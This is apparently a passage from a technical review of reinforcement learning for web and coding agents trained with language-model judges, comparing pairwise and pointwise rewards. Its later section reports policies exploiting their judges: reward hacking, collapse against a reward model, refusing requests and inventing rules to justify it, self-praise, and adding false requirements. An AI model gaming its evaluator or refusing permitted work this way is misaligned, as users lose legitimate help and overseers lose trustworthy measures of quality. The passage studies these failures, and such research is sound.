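The method alternates between two stages for ten rounds. In the first, the current policy attempts 256 tasks on live websites while a program records the states it reaches. In the second, which doesn't use the browser, the policy writes a group of new candidate actions for each recorded state, and a judge marks each one correct or incorrect. The judge reads the task, the earlier actions and a screenshot with the proposed target marked in red, then writes a prediction of what the action would do before giving its verdict.

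GRPO then raises the probability of actions that scored above the group's average. The agent never executes these candidates, so it can learn that "Place order" is wrong without ordering anything.

The judge reads one candidate at a time, but its score still involves some comparison because the grading prompt tells it to think of alternatives and reject an action if a strictly better one exists.

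Suppose the judge labels each action correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. It then approves 80% of good clicks and 20% of bad ones. Individual updates are often wrong, but over many states good clicks earn 0.6 more reward on average, which pushes the policy in the right direction. Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors. If the judge never checks the shoe size at checkout, every update there can reinforce the same mistake.

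The table shows task success in per cent for policies with 4 and 8 billion parameters. "Imitation" trains on successful runs, and "matching" rewards candidates that match the action taken in a successful run.

| Training | WebVoyager, 4B | WebVoyager, 8B | Mind2Web-Live, 4B | Mind2Web-Live, 8B | Online Mind2Web, 4B | Online Mind2Web, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 25.6 | 18.1 | 20.8 | 16.7 | 12.2 |
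| Imitation | 29.7 | 31.8 | 26.4 | 23.6 | 23.7 | 26.9 |
| Matching | 34.7 | 33.8 | 27.8 | 25.0 | 29.9 | 26.2 |
| PRO-CUA | 42.4 | 43.2 | 34.7 | 30.6 | 28.8 | 28.2 |

PRO-CUA did best in five of the six columns. The gains were largest on WebVoyager, whose websites most resemble those in the training tasks. The Mind2Web-Live percentages are consistent with a test of about 72 tasks, so the 4B policy's lead over matching there is about five tasks.

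Much of the gain seems to come from having more data. When He and colleagues trained the 4B policy only on states from successful runs, it reached 34.7% on WebVoyager with matching and 36.6% or 36.8% with a judge, depending on the judge. The full method can also learn from failed runs, which have no reference action to match, and it reached 42.4%.

In that restricted test, GPT-5-mini as judge approved about half of the actions and Qwen3-VL-4B approved more than 70%, yet the trained policies' success rates differed by only 0.2 points. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so a uniformly lenient judge does little harm unless it approves every candidate.

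This is good evidence that training tolerates differences in strictness. It is weaker evidence that training tolerates wrong rankings, because the experiment didn't vary how often the judge ranked a bad click above a good one. He and colleagues didn't use the same judges to select clicks at run time, so their comparison with run-time selection rests on argument rather than measurement.

### Turning preferences into rewards

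Reinforcement learning needs a number for each candidate, and the simplest one a pairwise judge can provide is the win rate, which is the candidate's wins divided by its number of rivals. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used this reward for whole responses. Each comparison produces one win and one loss, so a group's average win rate is always one half, whatever the quality of its candidates.

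Suppose four clicks on the sold-out page have step values of 0.05, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02, and every verdict is right.

| Step value | Binary score | Advantage | Win rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1.34 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.34 |

The binary scores produce no update, while the win rates strongly reinforce the least bad click. GRPO's scaling is partly responsible. If a scorer returned the four step values exactly, dividing by their standard deviation would also give the first click +1.34. An absolute score therefore doesn't prevent this problem if the training method discards its scale.

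A step's win rate also depends on the steps it is compared with. Sorting the shoe list by price has a win rate of 1 when the two alternatives are scrolling and opening the popular pair, but 0 when both alternatives are links straight to the cheapest pair in size 42. A binary score for sorting could be 1 in both groups, although the step's advantage under GRPO would still change.

Reducing the number of comparisons increases this dependence. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes two procedures that run each pair in both orders. One compares every attempt with every other, which takes 56 calls for eight attempts. The other compares each attempt with a single "pivot" and takes 14 calls, but an unusually strong or weak pivot can make the remaining attempts hard to distinguish. *Think Before You Score* raises the same concern about sparse comparisons of generated images. It trains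 the reward model on pairs but gives the policy pointwise rewards.

Comparisons do help when scores bunch together. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), two language-model judges assessed descriptions of a simulated lander's behaviour, and both were more accurate when comparing descriptions than when scoring them. The stronger judge gave 274 descriptions a score of 0 and 731 a score of 9. When descriptions from the same training checkpoint were paired, half of the pairs were tied under its scores, compared with 2.7% under its rankings.

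### Preferences among attempts with the same result

Ties are common in software repair, where a program tests the finished code and returns only pass or fail. If all eight attempts at a task fail, the policy learns nothing from them under ordinary group-based training. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Behavioral Self-Rewarding, in which the policy compares its own attempts.

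The method splits the attempts at one task into two groups, passed and failed, and the policy compares pairs of attempts within each group. It judges failed attempts on progress towards finding the fault, useful evidence and sensible edits, and successful ones on efficient work and targeted changes. When judging, the policy reads shortened records of the attempts, without the agent's private reasoning, and a reference solution that it never sees while attempting the task.

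Each verdict names a winner and gives the preference a weight α of 1 (slight), 2 (clear) or 3 (strong). Buckets with fewer than five attempts get every comparison. In larger buckets, a tournament matches attempts with similar records, which reduces 28 comparisons to 20 for eight attempts. The team then fits a score s to each attempt by minimising

$$L=-\sum_{\text{comparisons}}\alpha\log\sigma(s_{\text{winner}}-s_{\text{loser}})+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i s_i^2.$$

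A strong preference counts as much as three slight ones. The last term keeps the scores finite when one attempt wins every comparison.

The next steps turn these scores into small rewards. The program standardises the scores within the bucket to get z, and then calculates

$$u=\operatorname{sign}(z)\tanh\left(\frac{\max(|z|-\delta,0)}{\tau}\right),\qquad R=y+a_y q.$$

Scores within δ of the average fall in a "deadzone" and earn no extra reward. The program centres the remaining values of u and rescales them to get q, which lies between −1 and 1. The test result y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and a limits the size of the extra reward in each bucket. As long as a₀ + a₁ is below 1, every passing attempt earns more than every failing one.

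In the main experiments, δ and τ were 0.5, and only failed attempts received an extra reward, with a₀ = 0.15. Suppose four failed attempts have standardised scores of 1.20, 0.30, −0.35 and −1.15. The middle two fall in the deadzone, so the rewards are 0.15, 0, 0 and −0.15. The team's training method subtracts the average of the other three rewards from each reward, which gives advantages of 0.20, 0, 0 and −0.20, whereas all four advantages would be zero with test results alone.

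Under this formula, a failed attempt that stands out from seven equally poor ones gets zero reward, because it is the only one outside the deadzone and centring cancels its reward. In most other groups, at least one attempt gets the full bonus or penalty, however small the real differences are.

The table shows the percentage of software faults repaired, averaged over three evaluation runs.

| Policy size and training steps | SWE-bench Verified, tests only | SWE-bench Verified, with preferences | SWE-bench-Live Lite, tests only | SWE-bench-Live Lite, with preferences |
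|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, 270 | 31.0 | 33.2 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| 14B, 400 | 32.1 | 34.7 | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| 32B, 270 | 34.4 | 35.5 | 7.7 | 8.6 |

The gains are small but consistent, and the method also helped on a third benchmark, which consists of command-line tasks. Random rewards of the same size left the smaller policy at 30.9% on SWE-bench Verified, so the content of the preferences seems to matter. The standard deviations, 0.2 to 1.7 points, come from evaluating the same trained model three times, and results might vary more between training runs.

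The comparisons added about 20% to training time. Longer training doesn't explain the gain, since the 14B policy did better after 270 steps with preferences than after 400 without them. The policy's verdicts agreed only moderately with a stronger outside model's (F1 of about 0.6 to 0.7), and late in training they agreed somewhat less.

Wu and colleagues also tried scoring each attempt alone against a list of criteria and ranking a whole bucket at once. Neither clearly helped in preliminary tests, but they didn't tune either method, so this is only slight evidence for comparing pairs.

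The method evaluates whole attempts of up to 40 steps, not alternative clicks at one state. It also combines preferences with tests that check, in absolute terms, whether an attempt succeeded. A shopping agent would need an equivalent of these tests, such as a program that checks the size and price of the shoes in the basket.

### Policies that exploit their judges

A policy in training can learn to satisfy the judge without getting better at the task. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* argues that wrongly approving a step does more damage than wrongly rejecting one. Suppose a reward model approves every correct solution and a share α of the wrong ones. If a share p of the candidates is correct and the program picks from those approved, its accuracy with unlimited candidates is

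$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\alpha}.$$

With p = 0.3 and α = 0.4, accuracy can't rise above 52%. If the model instead rejected some correct solutions but approved no wrong ones, accuracy would still approach 100%, only more slowly.

The paper's pair-trained scorer approved 47.1% of incorrect steps on one benchmark, compared with 69.3% for an existing model trained on single steps. The new scorer was also trained on different data, which included deliberately difficult wrong steps. Because a loss on pairs doesn't set the cut-off for approval, some of the improvement could reflect lower scores overall.

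Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence of exploitation in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. They trained mathematics policies with two pointwise PRMs, one learned from human step labels and the other from a language model's own probabilities that each step was right or wrong. The two PRMs were almost equally good at choosing one of eight solutions, at 60.0% and 60.1%.

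A policy with 7 billion parameters collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations when trained with the human-labelled PRM, and one with 1.5 billion collapsed after several hundred. Both completed training with the unlabelled PRM and showed no sign of exploiting it, although a third policy eventually exploited both PRMs. Checking the final answer on 10% of the problems didn't reliably prevent collapse with the human-labelled PRM.

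These results count against a general claim that training tolerates judge errors better than selection does. A PRM can be good enough to choose among a policy's existing solutions and still reward unusual solutions that the policy finds during training. He and colleagues saw no such collapse over ten rounds, but their judge wrote an analysis of each action, and their policies trained on different tasks.

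Pairwise judges have the same weakness, at least when they judge whole responses. Liu and colleagues trained some policies with pairwise judges and others with judges that score each response alone. They measured quality with a stronger model, which had also supplied the judges' training labels. When judges of either kind gave only a score or verdict, the policies' rewards rose but their measured quality eventually fell.

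Judges that reasoned in writing only appeared to solve this. The stronger model's scores kept rising, but the team found that a policy trained with a pointwise judge had learned to refuse requests, invent a rule to justify the refusal, and praise its own answer. A policy trained with a pairwise judge added false requirements that its own answer met and its rival's didn't. Both tricks also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge in a separate benchmark. On that benchmark's hard prompts, the pairwise-trained policy scored 86.2% and the pointwise-trained one 39.1%, though the pairwise judge was also the larger model.

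Pairwise training took about six times as long on the same hardware, so the team ran only a small experiment. That experiment can't show which kind of judge resists exploitation for longer. None of these experiments trains a policy against a pairwise judge of single steps.

A flaw in the judge also does no harm until the policy learns to exploit it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) used a judge deliberately built to accept any answer in a particular format. In one run, the policy began exploiting this flaw at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. In another, the policy produced only five such answers in 76,800 samples and never learned to exploit the flaw.

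PRO-CUA's grading prompt includes the agent's stated thought, so its policy could also learn to write more convincing thoughts. Wu and colleagues' reward bounds limit the damage from such tricks, because a failed attempt gets at most 0.15 even if the judge scores it highly, while a passing one gets 1.
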